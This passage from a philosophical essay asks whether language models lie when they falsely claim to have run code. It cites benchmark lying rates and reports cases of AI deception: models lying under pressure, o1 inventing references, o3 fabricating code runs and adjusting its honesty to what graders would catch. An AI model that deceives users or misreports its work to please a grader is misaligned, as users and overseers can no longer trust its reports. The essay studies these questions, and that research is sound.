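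If a model does have information that its statement is false, the statement may be a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, devised a way to measure lying separately from ignorance. They collected over 1,500 examples, each about a fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A neutral prompt asks the model about the fact several times, and its consistent answer counts as its belief *B*. Another prompt puts pressure on the model to say something false, for instance by asking for a misleading press statement, and yields its statement *S*. If *T* is the true answer, then

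$$\text{lie: } S \neq B, \qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B \neq T.$$

Their full definition of a lie also requires an intention to make somebody believe *S*. They built this intention into the examples instead of testing for it.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. DeepSeek-R1 lied in 42.9%, less than V3, so reasoning training doesn't always go with more lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Knowing that more of a model's beliefs are true evidently doesn't help us much in predicting whether it will state them.

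Some of these lies may be acting, and an author who knows that everyone recognises the fiction isn't lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent guarding a facility underneath the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with remarks about "seizing control of the narrative", as a novelist might. When the researchers asked models directly how plausible such prompts were, the larger and newer ones generally rated most of them unconvincing.

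To apply the method to the laptop sentence, we would first ask the model a neutral question about whether it has a laptop. If it consistently answers no but tells a user that it timed code on one, its statement contradicts its belief. If it consistently answers yes, Ren and colleagues would count it as honest but mistaken. Both verdicts depend on the assumption that the model's answer and its statement to the user are about the same thing. A judge model compares their meanings as English sentences, so the benchmark can't show whether the model's own states have that content too.

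### Four accounts of the laptop sentence

Whether meaning fixed by checked answers extends to unchecked claims depends on what fixes content. There are at least four accounts of this, and they treat "I ran the code on my laptop" differently.

On the *shared-parts* account, unchecked claims get content from the components they share with checked answers. "Code" and "ran" occur throughout the programming tasks on which developers train models, and whether code has run often matters to success, but "my laptop" plays no such role. So the model's state would be partly about running code, while the laptop part would be a gap, like "haunted" in the earlier library example. The claim can still be false, because if no code ran anywhere, none ran on the model's laptop, whatever "laptop" contributes.

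This account predicts that if researchers find a state that marks a code run in programming tasks, they can alter it in an ordinary conversation and change what the model reports about its laptop. But using the same word in both settings isn't enough. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at various points and checking whether the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure that they depend on the reasoning. If a model would have answered 77 without first writing "I ran this in Python", the success of that answer can't explain what the sentence means.

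On the *local* account, meaning fixed by checked answers does not extend to unchecked claims. Nanay restricts success semantics to the states that immediately guide an action. Quigley and Maynard measure grounding task by task, and say that a highly capable model may be ungrounded for some tasks while a limited one is well grounded within its own domain. On this account, "ran" could have content when the model is solving a checked programming problem but none when it is chatting about its laptop. The laptop sentence would then be false only by the meaning its words have in English.

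On the local account, the same internal state could have content in one conversation and not in another. If this seems strange, defenders can point to a comparable verdict about Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that such a creature's states wouldn't have settled content straight away. But a state that marks a run, unlike Swampman's states, has a history of contributing to success, and it doesn't obviously lose this history when the user changes the subject. To exclude the laptop conversation, the local account needs a way of dividing tasks that doesn't depend simply on what developers check.

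According to the *public-language* account, human text fixed the content of both checked and unchecked claims before any program checked an answer, and the rewards changed only what the model asserts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think and talk about it because they learned the word from others. A language model could learn words from people in the same way. It could then refer to laptops as easily as to code, since millions of people have written about both, and "my" would refer to whatever is speaking. The model's claim would have the same truth conditions as the English sentence, and it would be false.

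This account predicts that a model's words mean the same before and after reward training, though how often it makes particular claims may change greatly. The experiments on admitting ignorance fit this well. Song and colleagues' models went from answering impossible questions to refusing them when the reward changed, and nothing suggests that the questions changed meaning. The signals of truth that probes find in purely pretrained models also fit. But the shared-parts account is also consistent with both findings if pretraining can supply some of the parts.

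The public-language account is weakest in what it requires of pretraining. If Williams is right that pretraining selects for probable words rather than true ones, then on a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, pretraining gives most internal states no function of representing the world. Testimony connects the model's state to uranium but doesn't set a standard by which that state could misrepresent uranium. A defender can reply that a speaker's words get their standard from the community, so pretraining doesn't need to select for truth. This reply is plausible for words but less clearly works for internal states, which belong to no public language.

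The *approval* account starts from the fact that people or other models score unverified claims in training, so the standard of correctness for these claims may be plausibility or approval instead of the facts. The forum post *why is o1 so deceptive* suggests that training may have rewarded o1 for plausible answers. It argues that o1 supplied invented references even though it would agree, if asked, that a user who requests references wants real ones.

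This account has a modest and a radical version. In the modest version, approval explains why the model makes the claim, but the claim is still about running code. A salesman who tells customers whatever they like to hear is still talking about the car. This version is compatible with the public-language account and also predicts that false reports should become rarer where the grader can detect them and persist where it can't. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in a late version of o3, whose honesty changed with what it had learned about the grader's preferences.

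In the radical version, approval fixes the content itself, so "I ran the code on my laptop" means something like "You will accept that I ran the code on my laptop". Absurdly, the claim would then be true whenever a user believed it, and o3's fabrications would have been false only when they failed to convince. The radical version also gets the order of explanation wrong. A rater approves of the sentence because she takes it to mean that the code ran, so her approval depends on a meaning the sentence already has. A reward needn't respond to meaning, though. Stone and Stojnić imagine a flatterer that always begins its answer with "Yes", even when the rest contradicts the user. Rewarding this habit would explain why "Yes" becomes common, but it wouldn't give the word new content.

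### When the model really has a code tool

The accounts differ more clearly if the model can run code, as the released version of OpenAI's o3 can. A log of the tool calls then shows whether a run took place. Suppose the model runs the user's program on a server and reports, "I ran the code on my laptop." The English sentence is still false, but now only because the code didn't run on a laptop. The table shows what each account implies about the model's own state, using the radical version of the approval account.

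| Account | No code ran | Code ran on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | False | True as far as it goes |
| Local | No content, unless training checked such reports | The same |
| Public language | False | False |
| Approval | True if the user accepts it | The same |

The shared-parts account has the most surprising implication, which is that the model's state would be accurate while its sentence is false. This is because the part of the state that has content represents a run, and a run did take place. On the public-language account, both the state and the sentence are false.

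Reports that can be checked against a log remain unchecked if no reward depends on whether they match it, and the local account then treats them as it treats the imaginary laptop. If the developers start rewarding accurate reports, the reports acquire content on the local account, whereas on the shared-parts and public-language accounts they already had some and merely become more accurate. Instructions might matter too. Coelho Mollo and Millière cautiously argue that examples or instructions in a prompt can give a model a temporary function if they set a standard that depends on the world. Telling a model to report only runs that appear in the log might supply such a standard for one conversation, without further training.

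An experiment could test some of this. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks with a code tool, and reward only one for reports that match the log. They could then take the tool away and ask both what they had run. If the rewarded copy made fewer false claims, that would show a difference in accuracy, which is consistent with every account. To learn more, the researchers would have to look for the state that marks a run and alter it in both copies.

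If this changed both copies' reports the same way, defenders of the local account would have to explain why the state has content in only one of them. The researchers could also repeat the test on the pretrained model both copies came from. If the state already worked the same way there, the rewards were not needed to create it. If it appeared only after training with the tool, that would be the best evidence so far for the shared-parts account's claim that success in checked tasks helps determine what an unchecked report is about.
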